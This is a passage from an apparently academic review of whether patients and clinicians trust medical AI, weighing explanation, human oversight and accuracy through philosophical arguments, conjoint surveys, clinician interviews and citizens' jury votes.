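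Other philosophers think people can trust AI. Mainz (2023) objects in *Medical AI* that medical AI can be trustworthy on at least one philosophical account of trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends Baron's view that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have sound inductive grounds, which might include a long record of safe doses. Mitchell argues more modestly in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* that opacity alone should not entirely rule out trust. On these views, an opaque dosing system might earn a patient's trust through its results, without explaining its doses or having an oncologist approve them.

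Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020) reply to Hatherley in *Trust does not need to be human*. They define trusting a medical AI as relying on it with little monitoring or control of the things that make it trustworthy. This reverses the first step of the argument, because if trusting a system means checking it less, severe harm is a reason to trust it less. An oncologist who stops comparing the recommended doses with her patients' notes is trusting the system more, which leaves her patients less protected. Hanhart and Zohar adopt a similar definition and conclude that medical schools shouldn't teach doctors to trust an AI's outputs, even in a "calibrated" way. Doctors should rely on an output only as far as they can validate it for the individual patient. This is a reason to involve a human in dangerous decisions, but to keep checking the AI rather than to inspire trust.

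Kerasidou and colleagues would also put reliance before trust, which they think people can only give freely. In 2013, people objected to the commercial use and privacy risks of care.data, an English scheme to reuse patients' medical records for research and other purposes. The government later withdrew it. Kerasidou and colleagues say that asking people to trust technology companies in such circumstances is inappropriate or even dangerous. They want enforceable rules and penalties that make companies behave predictably, and trust would perhaps follow later. On this view, worse potential harm calls for stronger rules. A rule might require an oncologist to approve every dose, but it could also require clinical trials or make the manufacturer pay for injuries.

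### Trust in colleagues, hospitals and professions

Procter, Tolmie and Rouncefield (2022) argue in *Holding AI to Account* that trust depends on how people at work answer to one another. They draw on their observations of breast cancer screening and of meetings where specialists plan cancer treatment. Staff continually show one another that they are competent, and explain themselves when a colleague cannot see why they did something. They can fit the explanation to the listener and rephrase it if the listener looks lost. When an AI system suggests a diagnosis, the doctor must account for her own actions, and she can use the system's explanation to do so.

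This supports human involvement, since the doctor's trustworthiness is at stake. It also supports explanation, because she can tell her colleagues less about a decision made by an opaque system. If she tells them at a treatment meeting that the system chose an unusually high dose, they will ask why, and "it is usually right" may not satisfy them.

Patients also trust people they barely know, such as an anaesthetist they met ten minutes before being put to sleep. *Not someone, but something* (2025) attributes this trust to the structure around the clinician, including the profession and its standards, and to the knowledge that someone will answer for the decision. In *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, patients' good experiences with hospitals seemed to make them more willing to trust the technology their doctors used. Von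 Eschenbach himself recommends making the whole arrangement around an AI system more trustworthy, since trust in the AI depends on it.

If patients trust hospitals and professions, they may not need a person to review each decision. A head of oncology who answers for the dosing system and a regulator who can ban it might be enough. But according to Goisauf and colleagues, the sociologist Giddens held that people's trust in an institution depends on its "flesh-and-blood" representatives, such as doctors, so he would probably want someone more visible. A patient who never meets anyone responsible for her dose may find it hard to trust the hospital.

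Trust in an institution can also be misplaced. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a system for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hanhart and Zohar report that it missed 67% of patients with sepsis when outside researchers tested it. They argue that regulatory clearance, a hospital's decision to buy a system and good published results are legitimate reasons to trust the organisations behind it. None of these reasons shows that the system's output is right for a particular patient.

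### Treatments that nobody fully understands

Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades without knowing exactly how it stabilises mood, and many patients trust them. *AI-Mediated Relational Competence in Medical Education* reports the philosopher Alex John London's argument that opaque decisions are more common in medicine than critics of AI often acknowledge. In a passage Hatherley quotes, London says that anyone who wants people to trust a system must make its accuracy relative to the alternatives a central concern.

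One reply is that the psychiatrist can explain why she chose lithium for this patient, even though she doesn't understand how the drug works, and she orders blood tests to make sure the level is safe. With an opaque dosing system, nobody can explain why it chose a particular dose. Good average results don't show that the dose is right for one patient, but they don't show that lithium is either, since it helps some patients and not others. Good trials could give people the same kind of reason to accept an AI system's doses that they have for accepting the drug.

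Few AI devices have such evidence. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (Liu and Liu, 2026) cites an examination of 903 devices that the FDA had listed by August 2024. Public documents reported clinical performance studies for 505 of them. Only 41 of these devices had prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time, and 12 had randomised ones. Manufacturers may have done other studies without publishing them. Lithium shows that patients can reasonably trust a treatment nobody fully understands, but this doesn't justify trusting a device that has been tested less thoroughly.

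### When openness lowers trust

A hospital that told patients about this thin evidence might lose some of their trust. *AI-Mediated Relational Competence in Medical Education* cites a review which found that explanations can also lower clinicians' trust, or raise it, depending partly on how designers frame them. Goisauf and colleagues note that giving the public more information does not automatically increase its trust.

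None of this contradicts the claim that trust requires transparency, since transparency could be necessary for trust without being enough to produce it. But the objection does weaken the case for using transparency to make patients more willing to accept AI, because an honest account of a poor system should make them less willing. The experts in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* agreed that people should promote only warranted trust, or trust with good grounds. If that is the aim, an honest disclosure may succeed even when it lowers trust.

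### When a human's presence misleads

Human involvement can also lead people to trust a system more than they should. *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare* describes an experiment in which Juravle and colleagues gave people hypothetical diagnoses from human and AI doctors. People trusted an AI's diagnosis more when a human confirmed it, but their trust in a human's diagnosis hardly changed when an AI confirmed it. Telling them that the AI outperformed the human doctor made little difference to their trust in the AI.

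People are right to trust a diagnosis more after a second opinion if the second doctor has really examined the case. Suppose a dosing system recommends a dangerous dose for one patient in 1,000. A pharmacist who works out each dose independently and catches nine out of ten of these errors reduces the rate to one in 10,000, while one who approves everything leaves it unchanged. The patient sees the same signature either way and would probably feel equally reassured.

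A hospital could reply by publishing how often its reviewers find and correct errors. Patients could then tell a careful reviewer from one who reviews in name only, but their trust would depend on evidence about the reviewer as well as on her presence. Liu and Liu make a related point about institutions, that trust can result from legitimate governance but is not evidence of legitimacy.

### Eye screening without a specialist

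Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for signs of this damage and decides whether to refer the patient to a specialist. According to Hanhart and Zohar, it was the first system in any medical specialty authorised to make a diagnosis from such photographs without a physician reviewing them. In its main trial, it flagged 87.2% of the people who had the disease and cleared 90.7% of those who didn't.

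Suppose a rural clinic four hours from the nearest eye specialist uses this system to screen 1,000 people with diabetes, of whom 100 have the eye disease. If the system performs as it did in the trial, it will find about 87 of them, miss 13, and send 84 people without the disease on an unnecessary journey. Because a missed case could lead to blindness, the trust argument implies that a human should be involved.

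The only person available is a nurse who cannot read a retina. Hanhart and Zohar call autonomous screening the "limiting case" because a clinician has the verdict and the photograph but cannot check one against the other. Requiring the nurse to approve every result would add a signature but no check on the result. An explanation wouldn't help her much, since she couldn't tell whether a highlighted patch of retina was diseased. If the clinic instead required a specialist's approval, it might have to stop screening. All 100 people with the disease would then have to travel for an examination or risk losing some of their sight before anyone noticed.

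The trust argument compares a decision that involves a human with one that doesn't, but for these patients the alternative may be no decision at all. Because blindness is so severe, there is more reason to want a specialist, but waiting for one is also more dangerous.

The nurse can still take another photograph if the first is blurred, and refer anyone whose sight has changed, whatever the system's result. She can also learn which kinds of patients took part in the trial. This matters because the trial deliberately recruited people more likely to have the disease, so it doesn't directly show how far to trust a negative result in an ordinary clinic. In the example, about one in 65 people with a negative result has the disease. If 200 of the 1,000 had it, the figure would be about one in 29.

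Screening people again a year later could miss many of the same cases, because an AI system's errors tend to fall on the same groups of patients each time, as Hanhart and Zohar point out. If the misses were random, only about two of the 100 people with the disease would receive a wrong negative result twice. At worst, the system could miss the same 13 people again, unless their disease had become easier to see.

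A specialist could help remotely by checking a sample of the photographs. If she could read all of them promptly, the clinic would effectively have a specialist, and the argument for a human in the loop would apply in full. If she could read only some, she should concentrate on the negative results. Patients with positive results will see a specialist anyway, but nobody will otherwise examine the 13 people whom the system wrongly cleared.

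Patients could also be involved before screening starts, when someone has to decide how suspicious a photograph must look for the system to refer the patient. A lower threshold would find more of the 13 but send more healthy people on an eight-hour round trip. Liu and Liu call such a choice an "unclaimed decision" if nobody clearly takes responsibility for justifying it to the public. They argue that governance should be stricter when a system's effects are serious, widespread or hard to reverse, or when patients have no real choice about using it. For consequential uses, they want representatives of the people affected to help set the conditions. At this clinic, that could mean asking patients how many wasted journeys they would accept to save one person's sight.

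## What patients and clinicians say they need in order to trust AI

Patients at the rural clinic would probably say yes to both an explanation of their results and a specialist's involvement, which wouldn't help the clinic decide which to provide if it could afford only one. A choice-based conjoint survey tries to avoid this problem by having people choose between invented AI systems that differ in several ways at once. Researchers infer how important an explanation is to people from how often they choose systems that come with one, and from what they give up to get it, rather than asking them directly.

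*Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Ploug, Sundby and colleagues, 2021) reports such a survey of 1,027 adults, a sample meant to represent Denmark's adult population. On each of 12 pages, respondents read about three AI systems that a hospital might use to diagnose their illness or suggest a treatment, then picked the one they preferred or answered "None of these".

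The systems differed in six features, which Ploug and colleagues took from the literature and two focus groups: whether the system diagnosed or planned treatment, how explainable its decisions were, how well it performed, who was responsible for the final decision, whether anyone had tested it for discrimination, and how severe the diseases were. Because the software varied each feature independently, systems with a responsible doctor were, on average, no easier to explain than systems without one. Better explanations therefore cannot account for people's preference for a responsible doctor.

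### From choices to percentages

The software uses the choices to estimate a value, called a part-worth, for every option. The higher the value, the more likely people were to choose a system with that option. The values for each feature add up to zero, so a negative value means only that people liked the option less than the average for that feature. Adding up a system's values shows how attractive it was overall.

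Suppose system A performs only as well as a doctor and offers no explanation, but a doctor is responsible for the final decision. System B performs significantly better than a doctor and is as explainable as one, but the system itself is responsible for the decision. If the systems are otherwise identical, A scores 1.900 − 0.836 − 0.319 = 0.745 and B scores −1.900 + 1.106 + 0.267 = −0.527. On average, the Danish respondents would prefer A.

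The usual way to calculate a feature's weight is to divide its range, the gap between its highest and lowest values, by the sum of all the features' ranges. Explanation's range is 1.106 − (−0.836) = 1.942, and the six ranges add up to 7.898, so explanation accounts for 24.6% of the total.

| Feature | Most popular option | Least popular option | Range | Share of all ranges | Published weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
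| Final responsibility | A doctor (1.900) | The system (−1.900) | 3.800 | 48.1% | 46.8% |
| Explanation | As good as a doctor's (1.106) | None (−0.836) | 1.942 | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| Discrimination | Tested (0.602) | Not tested (−0.602) | 1.204 | 15.2% | 14.8% |
| Performance | Significantly better than a doctor (0.267) | Equal to a doctor (−0.319) | 0.586 | 7.4% | 6.6% |
| Type of decision | Diagnosis (0.123) | Treatment planning (−0.123) | 0.246 | 3.1% | 3.0% |
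| Severity of disease | Less severe only (0.060) | Very severe as well (−0.060) | 0.120 | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The published weights differ slightly from these shares and match a different calculation, which divides each feature's highest value by the sum of the six highest values. The order is the same in both calculations, with a doctor's responsibility well ahead of explanation and explanation well ahead of performance.

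### What the Danish respondents would give up

An explanation lost most of its value to respondents if it was worse than a doctor's. "Not as explainable as physician's decision" scored −0.270, much closer to the score for no explanation than to the score for one as good as a doctor's. Moving from no explanation to an inferior one covered only 29% of the range. A hospital that added a vague explanation to an opaque dosing system would therefore give these respondents little of what they wanted.

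The results don't show what respondents did want from an explanation. Ploug and colleagues described the explanation only by comparing it with a doctor's, and doctors differ in how much they explain. A respondent might have imagined an oncologist who goes through every blood test, or one who says the dose is standard.

Performance seems to matter surprisingly little, but every system in the survey was at least as good as a doctor. Respondents could give up an improvement in accuracy to get an explanation, but they never had to accept worse care than a doctor's. Ploug and colleagues left out worse systems because they thought hospitals were unlikely to adopt them, and they acknowledge that including worse systems would probably have changed the weight of performance. They also described performance without numbers, so "significantly better" could mean one fewer missed cancer in 1,000 patients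 or 50 fewer, and a respondent who imagined 50 might have chosen differently.

The survey's introduction may also have affected the answers. It told respondents that AI systems were quite good at diagnosis but sometimes made errors or treated patients unjustly, and that their conclusions could be hard to explain. Ploug and colleagues think the risk of bias from this wording is low, but they cannot rule it out.

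People doing other jobs may have different priorities. Ploug and colleagues cite a similar study in which industry experts chose between systems to help maintain aeroplane turbines. Performance had 61% of the weight in their choices, explainability had 20%, and the effort of introducing the system had the rest. These percentages are not directly comparable with the Danish ones because the experts' options did not vary who was responsible, but the study suggests that the Danish ranking does not apply to AI in general.

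### Two rankings from Singapore

Toh, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, adapted the Danish survey for Singapore. Between August and October 2023, 596 members of a health survey panel completed it. Responsibility had 31.5% of the weight, explainability 27.7%, testing for discrimination 15.9%, severity about 11% and performance about 9%.

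The abstract also reports "a stronger preference for explainability over doctor responsibility", which seems to contradict these weights, but the two statements are based on different measures. In the full results, responsibility had the larger range, while the option with the highest single value was an AI system whose suggestions someone could explain like a doctor's.

This can happen because responsibility has two options and explanation has three. Suppose, for illustration, that the weights are ranges of 31.5 points for responsibility and 27.7 for explanation. The values for each feature must add up to zero, so a responsible doctor gets 15.75 points and a responsible system gets −15.75. If people dislike the two poorer levels of explanation equally, those get about −9.2 points each and the best level gets about 18.5. The best explanation then has the highest value in the survey, but replacing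 it with a poorer one lowers the total by 27.7 points, less than the 31.5 points lost when responsibility moves from the doctor to the system.

When people must give up one safeguard, the size of the loss matters more than the highest value. By that measure, people in Singapore were slightly more reluctant to give up a responsible doctor than a good explanation, with a gap of about 4 percentage points, compared with almost 20 in Denmark.

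### A clinician in the room

For *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues asked 3,000 American adults to imagine a rash that could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. AI made an initial diagnosis from a photograph, as in the hospital's rash system. Each respondent saw six pairs of visits, chose one visit from each pair and rated how much they would trust each diagnosis. Bracic and colleagues varied whether a clinician was present, how well the AI performed, what data its developers had used and who had approved it. They did not vary explanation, so their results cannot show whether people would prefer a clinician or an explanation.

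They report how much each option changed the chance that someone would choose a visit:

| Option | Compared with | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
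| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| Training data representative of the US population | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| FDA approval | No FDA approval | +11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a prestigious medical centre | No such certification | +11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No such certification | +7.8 |

Respondents had to choose one visit from each pair, so an average visit had a 50% chance of being chosen. An effect of 18.4 points means that they chose visits with a clinician about 59% of the time and visits without one about 41% of the time. The options had similar effects on trust, although AI as good as a general practitioner raised trust more than a clinician's presence did.

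Bracic and colleagues conclude that performance mattered most to Americans, whereas in Denmark it had only 6.6% of the weight. The American survey included AI that was worse than a general practitioner, and people avoided it. Without that option, performance could have added at most 13.4 points, for going from the level of a general practitioner to better than a specialist, compared with 18.4 points for a clinician's presence. The American respondents therefore cared a lot about avoiding substandard AI, but once the AI matched a general practitioner, they valued a clinician's presence more than further accuracy.

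Toh and colleagues cite a survey of more than 13,800 hospital patients in 43 countries, in which about 70% preferred explainable AI even if it was less accurate than an opaque system. It is harder to say how much accuracy patients would give up, and the answer matters more for a chemotherapy dose than for a rash.

The American respondents valued local certification less than national approval, although they may learn more about their own care from local certification. AI can perform differently from one hospital to another, and Bracic and colleagues note that local review can show whether a system works where staff use it. People may reasonably trust the FDA more than a hospital they know little about, but their preferences do not reliably indicate which check would protect them best.

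### A responsible doctor may not check the case

Danish and Singaporean respondents put a lot of weight on who would be responsible for a decision. This is not clear evidence that they wanted a human in the loop, because a doctor can be responsible for a decision without reviewing it. Some respondents may have assumed that a responsible doctor would look at their case, but that wasn't stated in the survey.

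The only alternative to the doctor was "the system". Software cannot lose its licence or pay compensation, so people who rejected this option may just have wanted someone to be answerable. They might have been equally satisfied if the hospital or the manufacturer had accepted responsibility. The largest weight in both surveys therefore supports the claim that someone must answer for a serious error at least as well as it supports human review. The argument for explanation also starts from that claim.

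Bracic and colleagues come closer to studying human review because they use a clinician's presence at the visit to represent a human in the loop. But a patient may want a clinician there to answer questions, notice that she is frightened or look at another patch of skin. The results can't separate these reasons from a wish for someone to check the AI's diagnosis. A clearer test would offer people a doctor who reviews every result, a doctor who reviews only uncertain ones, and a doctor who is responsible for the system but doesn't see individual cases.

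In *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,514 posts, unprompted by researchers, from 14 medical communities on Reddit. Human oversight came up in 31.6% of the posts and explainability in 8.6%. The communities include clinicians and students as well as patients, and how often people mention something is only a rough measure of how much they want it. Still, the difference suggests that the preference for human involvement is not just a result of the options researchers offered.

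### Why severity seemed to matter so little

Severity had 1.5% of the weight in Denmark. This weight measures how much it mattered to respondents whether a hospital would use the AI system only for less severe disease or for very severe disease as well. It doesn't show that people want the same safeguards whether AI is assessing a rash or a tumour. The weight could be small for two reasons even if severity matters a great deal.

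Respondents may have disagreed about severity. If half wanted to keep AI away from severe disease and the other half wanted it used there most of all, their preferences would cancel out and the average would be close to zero. The Danish results show some sign of this, as the least educated respondents leaned towards restricting AI to less severe disease and the most educated leaned the other way. Toh and colleagues seem to have calculated each person's weights before averaging them, which would prevent this cancelling and may partly explain why severity had a much larger weight in Singapore.

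Severity could also change how much people want an explanation without having any weight of its own. Suppose people give the following values to four systems:

| | Less severe disease | Very severe disease |
|---|---|---|
| With an explanation | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Without an explanation | −0.5 | −1.5 |

An explanation adds 1 point for less severe disease and 3 points for very severe disease, so people want it three times as much when the disease is very severe. But the average value in each column is zero, so a conjoint analysis that reports only averages would give severity no weight. It would also show an explanation adding 2 points, which is wrong for both levels of severity.

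Ploug and colleagues report averages of this kind. Testing whether severe disease makes people want more explanation would require estimating how much they value an explanation separately for each level of severity. Even that would be a weak test, because the system for very severe disease also handled less severe cases. Experiments that change only the stakes of a decision can test the claim more directly.

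Toh and colleagues nevertheless recommend that Singapore adopt stricter standards of explanation for AI with higher clinical risk. They argue that demanding the best explanations everywhere would hold back innovation, which is a sensible practical reason to vary the standards. Their survey supports requiring good explanations in general, but it doesn't show that patients want them more for riskier decisions. Bracic and colleagues are more cautious, describing the rash in their study as a moderate risk and saying that the factors affecting trust probably vary between conditions.

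### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians have to act on an AI system's output, and they may get the blame if it is wrong. Mihut, Pantea and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, surveyed 287 people in Romania. Just over half were dental professionals, and the rest were mainly lawyers, forensic physicians and healthcare administrators. If an AI-assisted diagnosis was wrong, 77.4% would hold the clinician responsible, 49.5% the developer and 28.3% the healthcare institution (respondents could choose more than one). 74.0% said they would not use AI if legal liability was unclear, and 87.8% said they would not trust a recommendation if they couldn't verify the reasoning behind it.

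These answers are consistent, since a dentist who expects to be held responsible for a wrong diagnosis has good reason to want to know how the system reached it. But unlike the conjoint surveys, this one let respondents support every safeguard without choosing between them. About nine in ten also supported legal audits, standard clinical protocols and testing on diverse groups of patients. The high figure for verifiable reasoning therefore doesn't show that these respondents would choose it over a second opinion from a colleague.

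Many of the Romanian dentists surveyed might also struggle to check an AI system's reasoning. Only 25.2% had attended a course or conference on AI, and 44.6% gave themselves the lowest score for familiarity with the standards for testing AI. The sample was not random, so the exact percentages may not hold for Romanian dentists in general.

Doctors and nurses in other specialties make similar requests. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* surveyed German anaesthesiologists and internists about an algorithm that would help them decide how to treat patients who could not speak for themselves. More than 70% fully agreed that they wanted to be able to retrace its steps. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of acute-care clinicians agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases trust,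 but only 47% agreed that AI is reliable and accurate. Those interviewed also wanted the power to overrule AI. One nurse trusted it "only 50%" and still worked through the reasoning herself.

Clinicians may be wrong about what would make them trust a system. In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers*, Tun, Abdul Rahman and colleagues (2025) systematically reviewed studies from 2020 to 2024 because developers lacked clear advice on how to earn health workers' trust. Another systematic review, by Rosenbacke and colleagues, is summarised in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*. It found that clear, concise and clinically relevant explanations can increase clinicians' trust, while explanations that are confusing, demanding or badly suited to the task can reduce trust or have no effect.

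An explanation can also lead people to trust an AI more than they should. Health Education England, which was responsible for training NHS staff, describes software that looks for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays and highlights the areas that matter to its prediction. It highlights the same areas for most patients, whether or not they have a collapsed lung and wherever the collapse is. A doctor might find the highlighting reassuring, although she can learn almost nothing about her patient from it. Health Education England suggests it may be safer to treat such a system as opaque when judging an individual prediction.

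### When clinicians want more control, or less explanation

Interviews about AI agents provide the clearest link between severity and human oversight. For *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 11 physicians and 14 nurses in Germany. These clinicians were fairly willing to let AI schedule appointments, write documentation and coordinate care. They were more worried about letting it act alone when a task involved uncertainty, risk or professional judgement. How much independence they would accept depended on what could happen if the AI acted wrongly.

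They also expected to remain responsible for work they had handed over. One physician said he would still have to deal with the patient if something went wrong, and could not simply blame the AI. They wanted both explanation and oversight, so that they could understand why a system was acting and intervene if necessary. For example, a nurse who can stop an AI agent from changing a patient's treatment needs some idea of why it is making the change, but knowing the reason would be frustrating if she could not stop it.

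Most of those interviewed were describing their expectations of future systems, so their views may change with experience. Health Education England's interviewees also expected staff to be more confident in tools with milder clinical consequences, such as software that moves urgent cases up a queue without changing the care anyone eventually receives. For riskier tools, they thought staff might demand stronger evidence of safety and effectiveness. An explanation or a human reviewer might help a clinician cope without that evidence, but neither provides it.

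Clinicians do not always want more explanation when the potential harm is severe. *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* compared clinicians' views of AI in three hypothetical scenarios. The clinicians considered explainability important in all three, but less so in emergency triage, where a team had to set priorities quickly with uncertain information. An emergency patient may be in more immediate danger than one waiting for chemotherapy, but the doctor has less time to read an explanation. The scenarios differed in other ways, so time pressure may not be the only reason.

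In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, clinicians treating HIV needed to know why a system had flagged a patient as high-risk before they decided what to do, but some did not want an explanation for every prediction. Those clinicians might find a system more useful if it showed explanations only on request. An oncologist using such a system could ask for an explanation if she suspected a wrong dose, but nothing would prompt her to ask if the dose looked normal.

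The radiologists in *From resistance to reliance* wanted transparency but admitted that they might not fully understand the technical details. They regarded human oversight as a fundamental safeguard. The paper warns that heavy workloads could increase the risk of automation bias, and one of the German nurses feared that people would stop questioning AI because it usually works. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier research, found that clinicians often could not easily recognise bad advice, which makes a failure to question AI more dangerous.

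## Whether the demand for each safeguard grows with the stakes

The conjoint surveys could not show whether people value each safeguard more when an error would be worse. An experiment could test this by independently varying the stakes of the decision, whether it comes with an explanation, and whether a human is involved.

Suppose researchers describe the hospital's dosing system to eight randomly chosen groups. Four groups read that a wrong dose would cause a day of nausea, and four read that it could kill. Within each set of four, one group's system has no safeguard, one explains the dose, one needs an oncologist's approval, and one has both. Everyone then rates, from 0 to 100, how willing they would be to accept the dose. The averages, invented for illustration, might be:

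| | A wrong dose causes nausea | A wrong dose could kill |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 60 | 30 |
| Explanation only | 70 | 50 |
| Oncologist's approval only | 65 | 60 |
| Both | 75 | 70 |

The fall from 60 to 30 in the first row shows only that people are warier of AI when its errors can kill. The test of both claims is whether each safeguard adds more when the stakes are higher. An explanation adds 10 points when the danger is nausea and 20 when it is death, so the demand for explanation grows by 10 points. An oncologist's approval adds 5 points for nausea and 30 for death, so the demand for human oversight grows by 25. Statisticians call this kind of change in an effect an interaction. In this example both claims are correct, but higher stakes increase the demand for human oversight more than the demand for explanation.

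Several experiments come close to this design, but they measure different outcomes and most leave out one of the safeguards.

### Explanation seems more important when stakes are high

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the US and UK. In Study 1A, 170 Americans read about 20 uses of AI and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that each system was explainable "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole, 3 for reporting political news and 2 for organising pictures. In two more studies, with samples representative of the American and British populations, people rated explainability about 1.5 points more important for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones.

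Parole and picture albums differ in many ways besides their stakes, so Study 2 varied the stakes within each use. Its 84 participants considered AI that allocated vaccines, prioritised first responders after a hurricane, reviewed insurance claims, made hiring decisions or chose standby passengers for a flight. Each use had four versions, which combined high or low stakes with a scarce or plentiful resource. High stakes raised the rated importance of an explanation by 0.85 points, and scarcity raised it by 0.49. The effect of stakes was similar whether or not the resource was scarce.

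Study 2 is good evidence that people consider explanations more important in more serious decisions, because it varied the stakes while keeping the type of decision the same. But it probably exaggerates how much the stakes would matter to someone facing a single decision, since every participant saw all four versions and could compare them. Participants could also rate an explanation "extremely important" without giving up anything to get it, such as a more accurate dose for a patient.

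The effect of scarcity suggests that people want explanations partly to check that someone has shared out a resource fairly. Nussberger and colleagues mention a case in which administrators got COVID-19 vaccines ahead of frontline healthcare workers. The officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm", but it was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. An explanation would have made that excuse harder to use.

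Study 1A also tested whether people want less of an explanation when a human makes the final decision. Half the participants read about systems that made recommendations to a person, and the rest read about systems that decided on a person's behalf. The median rating was 4 in both groups. The odds of a higher rating were 1.23 times as great for systems that decided (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 1.67), so the true difference could be zero. Participants may have thought that a person who receives a recommendation, such as a doctor, needs reasons too. The study does not show how much participants wanted that person involved, because they did not rate the importance of it.

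### When an explanation costs accuracy

People seem to want explanations from accurate and inaccurate systems alike. In Study 3A, 261 Americans rated how important an explanation was for systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% accurate. The average rating was at least 3.72 out of 5 at every accuracy level, and only slightly lower for the more accurate systems.

The answers changed when people had to trade accuracy against explainability. Participants in Studies 3B and 3C used a slider that ran from a "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" system to a "not at all accurate" but "completely explainable" one. Nussberger and colleagues scored the midpoint as zero and a preference for accuracy as negative. Each of the 112 people in Study 3B judged every version of the five uses, while each of the 1,344 people in Study 3C saw only one combination of stakes and scarcity, which made the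 contrast less obvious.

| | Study 3B | Study 3C |
|---|---|---|
| Average position | −0.36 | −0.32 |
| Change when stakes were high | −0.42 | −0.28 |
| Change when the resource was scarce | −0.30 | −0.15 |

On average, people preferred accuracy, and more strongly when the stakes were high. The shift was small compared with how much people differed from one another. Individual answers had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, judging from the published test statistics. Nussberger and colleagues call the effects in Study 3C extremely small.

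The results of Studies 2 and 3B are compatible if higher stakes make people value both explanation and accuracy more, but raise the value of accuracy further. Suppose a patient values an explanation at 3 and accuracy at 3.5 when a wrong dose means nausea, and at 4 and 5 when it could kill her. She wants the explanation more when the dose could kill her, but she is also more willing to give it up for accuracy. This is consistent with the claim that severe harm increases the need for explanation, but these participants did not want explanation to take priority over accuracy in the most dangerous decisions.

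The slider is a crude measure of that choice. Nobody would want a dosing system that was "not at all accurate", however good its explanations, and a hospital is more likely to choose between a system that gives five dangerous doses in 10,000 and one that gives ten. The instructions also defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge may have made it more attractive. Their results therefore show whether people favor accuracy or explanation, but not how many extra errors they would accept for an explanation.

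Nussberger and colleagues worry about the preference they found. They borrow the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term "intellectual debt" for answers that people accept without understanding them. A doctor can prescribe an effective drug without knowing how it works, but the drug may be dangerous when combined with another. Similarly, an opaque diagnostic system might interact badly with another system that decides who gets scarce treatment. People were most willing to accept answers they didn't understand when the stakes were high, which is also when an unforeseen fault could do the most damage.

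### What two citizens' juries chose

People can set a slider in a few seconds, so they may not have thought much about what they were giving up. A citizens' jury gives a small cross-section of the public time to question experts and deliberate. In February 2019, two juries of 18 people met for five days each in Manchester and Coventry. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes how the jurors chose between three automated systems for each of four decisions. System A gave a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert. System B gave a partial explanation and matched the expert's accuracy. System C gave no explanation but was more accurate than the expert.

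| Decision | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching a donated kidney to a patient | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Assessing an offender in the criminal justice system | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In healthcare, the jurors voted overwhelmingly for accuracy. High stakes cannot be the only reason, because a wrong judgement about an offender can also do serious harm, and that decision received the most votes for a full explanation.

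The jurors' reasons suggest that they were thinking about what each person could do with an explanation. A rejected applicant could use one to improve her next application, and an offender could learn what to work on in rehabilitation. The jurors saw less use for one in the stroke scenario, noting that doctors do not normally explain how they reached the diagnosis. One group compared being matched with a kidney to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came up, though a patient who was passed over for the kidney might want an explanation.

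They also doubted that accuracy meant the same thing in every case. They did not think there was necessarily one best person for a job, and they worried that the systems for recruitment and criminal justice were based on subjective or biased data. An explanation could help people find and challenge that bias. If a system's "correct" answers are questionable, its higher accuracy is a weaker reason to accept an opaque decision.

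Only 36 jurors took part, and the four scenarios differed in who spoke to them as well as in subject. In the healthcare scenarios, the jurors heard from people close to those affected, including a patient waiting for a kidney. In the others, they heard from people who might use the systems, such as recruitment staff. Hearing from a rejected applicant or a wrongly assessed offender might have changed some votes.

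The jurors could not vote for a human reviewer, but some of their comments were about the role of people. They were comfortable with an opaque system matching kidneys to patients, but thought a doctor should tell patients the result and answer their questions. In criminal justice, they doubted that AI could do such a complicated task without human involvement.

The votes contrast with a survey of 170 physicians, cited by van der Veer and colleagues, in which 88% preferred explainable AI. The physicians did not have to give up any accuracy for explanations, which may account for much of the difference. An exploratory experiment by Nussberger and colleagues found no difference in attitudes to explanation between people who took the perspective of an affected patient and people who took that of someone responsible for the decision.

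### Human oversight of government decisions

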